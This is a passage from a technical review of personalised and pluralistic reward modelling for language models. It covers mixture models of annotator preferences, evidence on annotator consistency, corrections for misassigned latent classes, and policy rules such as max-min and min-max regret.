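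Eldagla and colleagues also ran two controls to check that their method could have found such differences. In the first, 60 artificial users judged the same responses according to different values. In the second, the researchers took the real PRISM responses and added a preference that was positive for one group of users and negative for another. The table compares a single direction for everyone with a direction fitted to each user:

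| Data | One direction for everyone | User's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM, no added preference | 57.3% | 54.2% |
| PRISM, two opposed groups added | 57.3% | 87.7% |

The method can therefore find two opposed groups with only about 15 comparisons per person, if the groups differ strongly enough. But even the weakest added preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be 1/64 of its size, and the added preference would be about 32 times larger than that component. This comparison is rough because real differences are not spread evenly. Testing weaker added preferences would show how small a group difference the method can detect.

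Eldagla and colleagues limit their claim to what this method can recover from these datasets with one reward model's representation of the responses. The result doesn't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the representation encodes differently. A reward model trained to give everyone the same reward may also have discarded features that matter to only some people. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own direction.

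### Why single basis directions have no meaning

If the per-user terms had improved prediction, a researcher might have wanted to name the basis directions "caution" or "brevity" and treat them as the values that divide people. The model does not allow this. For any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw$$

so replacing $V$ with $VR$ and all the weights $w$ with $R^{-1}w$ leaves every reward unchanged. Suppose a user gives weights of 2 and 1 to the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 on the directions $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$ produce the same total, $2v_1+v_2$. The data can't show which pair of directions is the right one.

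Label switching is a special case in which $R$ only reorders the columns. Relabelling can choose among a mixture's finitely many equivalent numberings, but not among the infinitely many equivalent versions of a basis. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the products $V\bar{w}$ and $V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$, which are the same in every version.

Even these products can differ and still have nearly the same effect. The researchers divided 941 users into two random halves and fitted each separately. The cosine similarity between the two shared directions was 0.37, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. But the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did, with 67.0% accuracy against 67.2%. Comparing predictions is therefore a better test of whether two fits agree than comparing parameters.

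### An error that made accuracy look high

Eldagla and colleagues compared their method with LoRe, a personalisation method that Bose and colleagues published in 2025. LoRe models each user's reward function as a blend of $K$ shared reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. While running LoRe's released code, Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in how it prepared the data.

The code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the reward model's input had brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response. The model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone, and held-out accuracy was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues gave both responses the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model's. They report that LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence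 that this fault explains the difference from the published accuracies.

Held-out testing didn't expose the error because the held-out data had the same punctuation. All the columns of the fitted basis had converged on one direction, which was a warning sign. The code was also supposed to keep the basis close to the original reward model's direction, but it mistakenly used an unrelated part of the network.

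### The same annotators two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did find a gain from personalisation on PRISM data, although a small one. They invited PRISM participants back two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which:

- a standard model
- the same model after training on everyone's PRISM preferences (the pooled model)
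- a personalised model, also trained on everyone's preferences but with a learned code for each participant
- a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt

The participants first saw one response from each model and picked their favourite. They chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. Most of the personalised model's improvement over the standard model therefore came from training on preferences in general. The personalised model would win an estimated 53% of direct contests with the pooled model, an advantage that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).

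After longer conversations, participants did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other. They rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, a significant difference. They would also have paid 10 cents more per week for it, but this difference was not significant.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain why Kirk and colleagues found a gain and Eldagla and colleagues didn't:

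| | Eldagla and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between people | Weights on directions in a fixed representation | A learned code, trained together with the language model |
| What the personalised version competes with | The same fit without per-user terms, or with another user's direction | A separately trained pooled model |
| Test | Held-out comparisons from the original datasets | New conversations with returning participants |
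| Gain from personalisation | About zero | Small, and significant on some measures |

Each participant's code is a weighted combination of shared vectors, so it has the same ambiguity as the basis directions. A better personalised model would not show which groups exist, or whether people form groups rather than varying continuously.

The pooled model may also adapt to groups without using any codes. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model trained on pooled data can learn which answers suit which questions. The personalised model's advantage would then understate how much people's preferences differ.

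Inconsistent answers limit what any personalised model can achieve. When Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with their ranking in the same trial, the top model was the same in only 68.8% of cases. People's stated preferences seem more stable. When people were shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. Persistent differences may therefore exist even though individual choices are a poor measure of them.

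Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users closely reproduced the overall popularity of the four models. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the real person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and they were far more alike than the real participants. Recovering groups may therefore be much harder with real annotators than with simulated ones.

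The personalised and pooled models differ in their training procedure as well as in their use of personal codes, so the small gain may not come from personalisation. The experiment could have separated the effects of training and personalisation by giving some participants a model with another person's code, but it did not.

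## Checking fitted components against the annotators themselves

If a component corresponds to a kind of person, its members should give similar answers when asked again and still belong to it when they answer new questions later. They should also differ from other annotators in what they value, not just in which prompts they saw or how they used the interface. Researchers can check this by contacting the annotators again or collecting other information about them.

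### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a small retest of preferences between AI responses. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if everyone chose their favourite four times out of five, or if 36% of answers were fixed and the rest were coin tosses. People repeated 74% of their "much better" judgments and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

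Moral choices can be more stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. On controversial choices, participants departed from their own more common answer about 10% to 18% of the time. The 82 participants in the second study almost never did so on uncontroversial choices.

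One of the controversial choices split 53:47, so anonymous votes would have looked almost like coin tosses. But on average, each participant picked the same patient 86% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would score about 59% over 20 repeats, because the measure counts whichever patient they picked more often. By the covariance identity given earlier, persistent disagreement was roughly 0.6, out of a maximum of about 1, so most of the even split came from people with fairly firm, opposed views.

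### Identical content, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the existing PRISM data for repeated ratings. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average difference of 35 points. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

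Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. They classified another 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers assigned these labels without asking the annotators, relying on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable view of, say, a greeting.

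We also can't use the 44 cases to estimate how often people are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for having scores at least 15 points apart. The paper reports that 136 of 683 pairs of similar prompts (20%) received scores at least that far apart. But the responses were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The rate is about 55% in a larger pool, but the researchers matched those pairs by their prompts too.

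An annotator's scores can change while their preferences between responses stay the same. An annotator who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day will look inconsistent in this analysis but may still choose the same response from every pair.

### What a consistency filter removes

A developer might respond by removing inconsistent annotators before fitting a mixture. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator

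$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of their ratings}}$$

where the random sets contain as many ratings as the theme. Annotators below the median on this measure rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. Removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Random halves would be a useful comparison, since they would probably flip some verdicts too.

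However, this measure compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts within a theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose a theme has five prompts, ranging from mild to severe. An annotator who rates them all at 90 has no variance within the theme, while one who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 has a lot. The second annotator may be consistent but distinguish more finely between the prompts. The strong negative correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating (−0.65) may mean that permissive annotators make finer distinctions rather than answer carelessly. If so, the filter would remove a group with different values, which is the kind of group a mixture model is supposed to find.

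The results also don't support dividing annotators into a careful group and a careless one. Inconsistency varied continuously between annotators, and demographic and psychological characteristics explained little of it. In the researchers' statistical model, the variance in inconsistency between themes was more than four times the variance between annotators.

Actual repeats would be a better basis for a filter. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate the extra cost at 5% to 10%. If an annotator gives the same answer on 75% of 20 repeats, that rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is precise enough to find people who click at random, but not to rank the others reliably.

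### Staying in the same component

Testing a component requires asking annotators new questions, because repeating a question only tests whether they give the same answer. A researcher can fit the mixture once, keep its components fixed, and compute each annotator's membership probabilities separately for each of two sessions with different questions. If the components represent kinds of people, most annotators should fall in the same component both times.

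How many annotators should stay in the same component depends on how informative their answers are. In the earlier example, two equally large groups choose response 1 with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If each person's 32 answers are split evenly between two sessions, only about 79% of people will be placed in the correct component in each session, even when the components themselves are right. About 66% of people will therefore be placed in the same component both times, although nobody has changed group. A researcher should compare the observed agreement rate with a simulated rate like this one instead of expecting it to be close to 100%.

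In a related test, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of the same person's choices. The models' predictions differed significantly between sessions, which suggests that people may change how they decide from one day to the next. Sampling error may explain some of the difference, because each session had only 60 choices. This kind of test could easily fail for AI responses, because per-user terms did not improve predictions at all in the study by Eldagla and colleagues.

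Passing the test would show that differences between annotators persist, but not that the annotators form groups. If a mixture splits a continuous range of preferences in two, annotators far from the split will also stay on their side of it.

### Components as passing states

A component might also represent a temporary condition that many annotators go through. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress from disturbing material and poor working conditions changes which responses annotators prefer. If $s$ is an annotator's state at the time of a judgment, the pooled preference is

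$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = E_s\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

If there are only a few distinct states, this has the same formula as the anonymous mixture, with states in place of groups. The mixing weights could then measure shares of working time rather than shares of annotators.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but presents no new data. Its numbers are illustrative. For example, a state that affects 20% of judgments and shifts them by 15 percentage points would move the pooled preference by 3 points. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain affected people who compare AI responses.

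Annotator identifiers alone aren't enough to tell temporary states from groups of annotators. Suppose each annotator completes one session, half of them while tired and half while rested. All of a person's answers then come from the same state, so a mixture model that links each person's answers can confidently assign everyone to a "tired" or "rested" component that looks like a type of annotator. A second session at another time of day would reveal the mistake.

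Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many annotators at once after an event such as a new set of instructions. Drift that disappears after accounting for the prompts, the instructions and the version of the chatbot would count against their hypothesis. Changes shared by many annotators can make a component seem better supported than it is. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in clusters of 200, and judgments within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1. Together, the 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

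The kidney study gives some evidence against passing states as a general explanation. Its participants answered short surveys over two weeks, so a state lasting a day or two could not have produced most of the stable disagreement. But they did not work long shifts reading distressing text.

### Clusters that predict better than demographics

Another check is whether components are related to something known about the annotators apart from their answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared clusters based on people's ratings with demographic groups. Their method has four steps:

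1. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them.
2. A second language model learns to predict the person's other ratings from the profile.
3. An algorithm takes 100 randomly sampled profiles and searches for the two, four or eight that best predict everyone's ratings when each person gets the profile that suits them best.
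4. New people join the cluster whose profile best predicts some of their ratings, and the researchers test the predictions on the rest.

On three datasets, clusters predicted people's responses better than the most predictive single demographic question did. Two clusters did better than country on DICES, a dataset of judgments about toxic chatbot conversations. Four clusters did better than religiosity on a hate-speech dataset and better than political ideology on OpinionQA, a set of answers to US opinion polls.

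The clusters were related to demographics in some datasets but not in others. On OpinionQA, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the algorithm had no information about ideology. This is good evidence that those clusters reflect a real difference between people. The DICES clusters cut across every demographic group, but that doesn't count against them, because tolerance for offensive language may have little to do with age or country.

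Demographic groups are a weak baseline, however, because they use only one fact about a person, whereas the clusters use that person's earlier ratings on the same task. The result therefore shows only that people's ratings predict their other ratings better than their country does.

Two clusters can predict well even if annotators don't form distinct groups. In Sorensen and colleagues' tests on DICES and OpinionQA, two clusters kept 60% and 51% of the improvement in prediction that came from using people's earlier ratings directly, and eight clusters did about as well as individual profiles. If tolerance for offensive language followed a normal distribution, dividing people at the average would capture 64% of the variance, and the best division into eight would capture 97%. Sorensen and colleagues used a different measure, but the pattern is similar. Their two DICES profiles, one with high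 tolerance and one with strong reactions to negativity, could be two ends of a single scale.

Good prediction also doesn't make the clusters unique. Another sample of 100 profiles might give different clusters that predict equally well, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings. The comparisons with demographics used ratings and opinion answers, not choices between AI responses. The researchers converted PRISM scores into pairwise choices, but the results were noisy because there were only 8,000 of them.

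### Why assigned groups look too similar

To find out who belongs to a component, a researcher may assign each annotator to their likeliest component and compare the assignments with age, country or politics. This makes populations look more alike than they are. Suppose 70% of younger annotators and 30% of older ones truly belong to component 1, and 20% of the members of each component end up in the wrong one. The shares assigned to component 1 are then

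$$\text{younger: } 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

$$\text{older: } 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

so a true gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 24. In general, if a share $e$ of each component's members is misassigned, the gap shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. *StepMix* (2023), a software package for these models, gives an intuitive explanation. Errors put members of one class among those assigned to another, so the more errors there are, the more similar the assigned classes become.

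Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars (2004), in *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables*, proposed a correction that reverses this calculation. In the example, the true share is

$$\frac{\text{observed share} - 0.2}{0.6}$$

which turns 62% and 38% back into 70% and 30%. A later version gives each annotator weights instead. A person assigned to component 1 counts as 4/3 of a member of component 1 and −1/3 of a member of component 2. The negative weights look strange but give the right totals on average.

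*Latent Class Modeling with Covariates* (Vermunt, 2010) presented two improved corrections. One treats the assigned component as an answer to a single question with known error rates, and estimates by maximum likelihood how true membership depends on age or other characteristics. *Relating latent class membership to external variables* (Bakk and Kuha, 2020) describes a two-step method that does not assign people to components. It keeps the fitted components fixed and uses each person's original answers to estimate how membership depends on their characteristics. Replacing the most likely component with one drawn at random from the membership probabilities does not solve the problem.

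A correction can't restore the information lost to the errors. In the example, dividing by 0.6 raises the standard error of the gap by two thirds.

### When the corrections fail

The corrections use error rates estimated from the mixture itself, so those rates are right only if the components are right. For example, if annotators' highest membership probabilities average 0.8, the estimated share of wrong assignments is 20%.

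Suppose each annotator answers two questions. Both split 50:50, and 68% of people choose the same numbered response on both. A mixture of two equally large components, one favouring response 1 and the other response 2, fits these data if members choose their component's favourite 80% of the time on each question. It fits equally well if they choose it every time on the first question and 68% of the time on the second. Assigning annotators to components by their first answer misplaces 20% of them under the first mixture and none under the second. If the share assigned to one component then differs by 24 points between younger and older annotators, correcting for misplaced annotators gives a gap of 40 points under the first mixture and 24 under the second. Asking more annotators the same two questions would not show which mixture is right, because two answers per person don't identify the components.

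Differences in how many questions people answered can cause another error. The model tends to assign annotators with few answers to the larger component, because the mixing weights then affect the assignment more than the answers do. If older annotators answered fewer questions, they would seem to belong to the minority component less often, even if age had no effect. A correction that uses one set of error rates for everyone would not fix this, but the two-step method can, because it uses each person's actual answers.

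In their basic form, all these methods also assume that age affects answers only by changing which component people are likely to belong to. This assumption fails if, for example, older members of a component dislike slang more than younger members do. The stepwise corrections can also be biased when components are hard to tell apart. According to Bakk and Kuha, this is a risk when entropy is below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that the answers determine everyone's component with certainty.

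In that situation, estimating the components together with their relationship to age gives more precise results. But age then helps define the components, so their relationship to age is no longer an independent check. In a US social survey example, Bakk and Kuha did not report the estimates from this approach because adding income to a model of social status distorted the classes so much. The same concern applies to Gormley and Murphy's four Irish voting blocs, which they estimated together with the effects of age and satisfaction with the government.

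### Stable differences that are not values

A component can pass a retest and correlate with demographics but still not represent different values. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example in which annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were. When they saw the same pair again in reversed order, their ratings were always within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between annotators on overall similarity was low, at 0.37 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators probably had different but stable ideas of what "similar" means. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem with "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Unlike a retest, interviews or more precise instructions can reveal these differences.

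Differences in the prompts annotators see can also create apparent groups. Suppose everyone prefers the shorter response 80% of the time on factual questions and the longer one 80% of the time on requests for advice. Annotators who see 90% factual questions and 10% requests for advice will choose the shorter response 74% of the time, and those who see the reverse will choose it 26% of the time. A mixture model fitted without accounting for prompt type may separate them into a group that prefers shorter responses and a group that prefers longer ones, although everyone has the same preferences.

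This could affect PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts and judged different responses. Sorensen and colleagues' profiles of these participants contrast people who appreciate simplicity with people who appreciate "nuanced and comprehensive answers". The contrast may reflect the participants' values, the questions they asked, or just the length of the responses. Giving people from both clusters the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

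Length, screen position and language are other possible causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | How it could create a component | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Some annotators avoid reading long text, or treat length as a sign of effort | See whether the components still predict choices between equally long responses |
| Position on the screen | Some annotators tend to click the response on the left | Repeat comparisons with the positions swapped |
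| Language | The chatbot writes better in some languages, so annotators judge different material | Have bilingual annotators judge the same comparisons in both languages |

The effect of position depends on how the interface arranges the responses. If the order is random, annotators who always choose the left response appear indifferent between the chatbots, and a mixture model may put them in a noisy component. If one chatbot's responses always appear on the left, the same annotators appear to have a strong preference for that chatbot.

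## What wrong groups do to a reward model

Developers can't always run these checks, and components may fail them. Whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the mixture. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the changes to a reward function that don't affect the data with those that don't affect the result of a task. If a change affects neither, the ambiguity is harmless. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer who only wants the best policy (a rule for choosing responses) can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one.

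The same test applies to mixtures. Two mixtures that imply the same votes forecast votes equally well, but they may call for different policies.

### One vote, two policies

Suppose response 1 gets 60% of the votes in each of two populations. In the first, 60% of people firmly prefer response 1 and 40% firmly prefer response 2. In the second, 20% firmly prefer response 1 and 80% are indifferent. People get a reward of 1 from a response they are happy with and 0 otherwise, so indifferent people always get 1.

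If a chatbot gives response 1 with probability $p$, the opposed groups get average rewards of $p$ and $1-p$. In the other population, the people who care get $p$ and the indifferent get 1. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it actually gets. Here are the best policies under three rules:

| Rule | 60% for, 40% against | 20% for, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
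| Maximise average reward | Always response 1 | Always response 1 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's reward | Response 1 half the time | Always response 1 |
| Minimise the largest regret | Response 1 half the time | Always response 1 |

Always giving response 1 leaves 40% of the first population with no reward, but it harms nobody in the second. If the developer wrongly assumes that the groups have opposing preferences, the chatbot gives response 2 half the time, which halves the reward of the 20% who care and benefits nobody.

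Average reward gives the same policy in both cases because opposed preferences of equal strength cancel in the average, just as they do in the votes. The other two rules ignore the size of each group, so a small, spurious component can change the policy they choose. As shown earlier, careless clicks by people who share the same values can look like a 5% dissenting minority. A developer who tried to protect that minority would make the chatbot give response 2 half the time, even though everyone prefers response 1.

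### Training for the worst-off component

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to fitted components. Their method has four steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the component that gives their choices the highest probability.
2. Refit each component's reward function to its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the fit converges.
3. Find the component under which the chatbot's responses have the lowest average reward.
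4. Train the chatbot briefly to raise that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and return to step 3.

In their larger experiments, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. By the fourth round of fitting, every annotator was in the right group. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often the trained chatbots beat the original model in the eyes of each group. These are the results for the second group in each of three tests:

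| Test | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The middle column is probably the fairer comparison, because the clustering experiment used groups of equal size. Each test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF did better than the equal-groups baseline for both groups in all three tests, but most of the gains were small. Since the method had recovered the groups perfectly, these tests don't measure how it performs when the groups are wrong.

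Even with the right groups, the worst-off rule has another problem. Comparisons reveal differences between rewards, not their absolute level. If indifferent people in the earlier example got 0.5 from either response instead of 1, they would vote the same way, but any policy with $p$ of at least 0.5 would satisfy the worst-off rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose a developer scores each response by combining the rewards that different types of user get from it. Under weak conditions, the ranking of responses is the same for all rewards consistent with the preferences only if the score is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, which rules out taking the minimum.

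### Minimising the largest regret

Regret avoids the problem of levels, because adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change it. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine the components from EM-DPO, their method for fitting one language model per component, into a single chatbot. For component $k$ with reward $r_k$ and its own best policy $\pi_k^*$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

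$$R_k(\pi) = E_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - E_{\pi}[r_k]$$

The algorithm starts with equal weights on the components. It trains one model on everyone's comparisons, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to heavily weighted components. After a few batches it computes each component's regret, shifts weight towards the components with the highest regret, and continues training. The largest regrets at the end were:

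| Method | Opinion data | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mix of the component models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

These figures are for the fitted components, not the simulated groups, which is why the results list four regrets for three personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues refer to the components in the opinion data by country. They state that their method assumes EM-DPO has identified the groups correctly, but their tests didn't measure whether it had.

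If the fitted groups are wrong, low regret for them does not guarantee low regret for the real groups. Suppose a developer fits the 20/80 mixture to the 60% vote and has the chatbot always give response 1. The largest regret across the fitted groups is zero. But if the population is really split 60/40, the 40% who prefer response 2 have a regret of 1, the highest possible.

Regret also depends on how the component models were trained. A model that moved further from the original one during training can have a larger regret even if its annotators' preferences are no stronger.

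*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels on a dataset of film ratings. Its method compares a response's reward with a running average for the user's cluster. With the original cluster labels, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 71.9% for a standard method without clusters. The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was 11.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the standard method. As the researchers replaced more labels with random ones, accuracy fell gradually and the gap widened. The gain in accuracy disappeared when all the labels were random.

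Random errors are a relatively mild test, because they affect all clusters alike. A mixture model is more likely to make systematic errors, such as merging a minority into a component of indifferent people. Li and colleagues warn that their method might learn spurious links between preferences and demographics, and suggest examining misclassification errors in each group.

### Average, personalise or ask?

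Before choosing how to balance groups, a developer needs to know whether a disagreement involves groups at all. In their simulation of this choice, Saravanan and colleagues set thresholds for hidden indifference $\alpha$ and persistent disagreement $\tau$. The developer should ask for more information if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.15, personalise the answer if only $\tau$ does, and average out the noise otherwise. Applied to the 60% vote, this rule gives three different answers:

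| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses response 1 six times in ten | 0 | 0 | Average |
| 60% firmly for, 40% firmly against | 0.96 | 0 | Personalise |
| 20% firmly for, 80% without a preference | 0.16 | 0.80 | Ask |

No method can reliably choose between these actions from anonymous votes. The votes have the same distribution in all three populations, so a method that uses only votes must choose any given action with the same probability in each population. If it personalises 90% of the time, it is right 90% of the time in the second population but wrong at least 90% of the time in the others. By the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, if two populations need different actions, the error rate is at least 50% in one of them. With three populations that each need a different action, it is at least two thirds in one.

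In the simulation, the votes-only rule always averaged, which was correct by construction on 120 of the 360 questions. Using repeats and abstentions together solved this, but each question received 512 anonymous votes, up to 64 repeated answers, and up to 64 answers that allowed abstention.

Even with 64 repeats, the estimate of $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.13, so roughly 15% of the questions that needed averaging would still appear to need personalisation. The theorem guarantees the right action on all 360 questions, with 95% probability, given about 20,000 repeats and 81,000 votes per question. Such bounds are usually far higher than necessary, but preference datasets often have only one vote per comparison.

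The rule also simplifies what the developer should do. If the 80% abstain because both responses are equally good, the developer doesn't need to ask them anything and can always give response 1. If they abstain because the question is unclear, asking makes sense. Separate options for "equally good" and "can't compare" would help tell these cases apart.

### What average reward requires

Shirali and colleagues start from a fixed goal, a single chatbot that maximises average reward over user types, and study how much the developer needs to know about annotators to reach it. They prove that anonymous votes are not enough here either. In the earlier example, average reward gave the same policy for both populations only because the opposed preferences were equally strong. If instead 80% of people prefer response 1 by 1.1 units and 20% prefer response 2 by 6 units, response 1 still gets 60% of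 the votes under the Bradley-Terry model, but response 2 has the higher average reward, by 0.32 units. The vote would be the same if everyone preferred response 1 by 0.41 units, but then response 1 would have the higher average reward.

Shirali and colleagues add that further assumptions might make the types identifiable from anonymous data. For example, Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two components is identifiable, with some exceptions, when there are at least five shared items.

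A small amount of annotator information already helps. If $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, the vote share is approximately

$$E_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

Ordinary DPO in effect uses only the first term. In the example, that term predicts a 42% vote for response 1, and adding the variance term raises the prediction to 58%, close to the actual 60%. Shirali and colleagues can estimate the variance without knowing each person's type, but they need pairs of answers from the same person. They train a model to predict how likely one annotator is to give any two particular answers, then apply it to the case where both answers are to the same comparison. The model thus infers the same information that identifies persistent disagreement, without anyone having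 to answer a question twice.

The correction is less accurate when some preferences are very strong. In the example, the estimated variance would be about 1.5 instead of 8.1, because people who prefer response 2 by 6 units vote almost exactly like people who prefer it by 4. This may help explain why corrections stronger than the theory suggests worked better in the simulations.

With an answer from every user type on every comparison, a developer can learn the best policy exactly, given enough data. The trick is to keep only the comparisons on which all types agree, because

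$$\frac{P(\text{all choose response 1})}{P(\text{all choose response 2})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

If two annotator types have reward gaps of 2 and −1 between two responses, both choose response 1 in 23.7% of cases and response 2 in 8.7%. The ratio is $e^1$, which gives the correct total gap of 1. But using only the cases where the types agree discards the other 68% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every method that trains the policy directly in this way and converges to the right answer must discard disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids this, but requires training and storing more models.

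One test of the agreement method used chatbot conversations and three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test comparisons, up from 89.6% for a model that ignored the types. For direct policy training, the match rate rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the simulation redrew the three types' answers to each comparison until they agreed, so it didn't measure the effect of discarding data. Real annotators with firm, opposite views might never agree.

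Both the agreement method and the separate reward models require the developer to know each annotator's type. If the types come from a fitted mixture, errors in the grouping carry over to the average.

### Using a mixture without naming groups

A mixture can still be useful if nobody treats its components as groups of people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that anonymous votes can't reveal the true distribution of preferences, so they look for any weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the vote shares. If 60% of annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, reward functions with 60% of the weight should rank response 1 higher.

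On four datasets, two to four reward functions predicted held-out vote shares more accurately than any single reward function that always sides with the majority. This baseline is weak because it predicts 0% or 100% for every pair. When votes split 60:40, its squared error is at least 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward could predict 60% and have no error. The result therefore doesn't show that predicting votes requires several reward functions.

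A mixture that matches the votes also doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. Suppose half the reward functions rank responses from shortest to longest and half from longest to shortest. Votes on every pair of responses split 50:50, as they would if all possible rankings were equally common. A chatbot that picks a reward function at random and gives whichever of three responses that function scores highest would never choose the medium-length one under the first mixture, but would choose it a third of the time under the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine choices from larger sets. Using the mixture to forecast pairwise votes avoids this problem, but still assumes that future voters and comparisons resemble those in the data.

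Developers can also use mixtures to measure uncertainty about a policy. They can fit the data with different priors, compute the best policy for each posterior draw, and see whether that policy changes. This needs no relabelling, because the best policy doesn't depend on how the components are numbered. For the 60/40 population and the others that give the same votes, the average-reward rule always chooses response 1, while the regret rule switches whenever the opposed share is above zero. The check assumes that the fitted models cover the realistic possibilities. If none of them allows for indifference or differences in strength, they may all lead to the same wrong policy.

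A third use is to let each user's own feedback choose between components. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, train one network with several reward outputs and use one to five labelled examples from a user to reweight them. This improved the accuracy of reward models by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. Shen and colleagues update the weight $w_k$ of component $k$ in a similar way,

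$$w_k' \propto w_k \, e^{-L_k/\tau}$$

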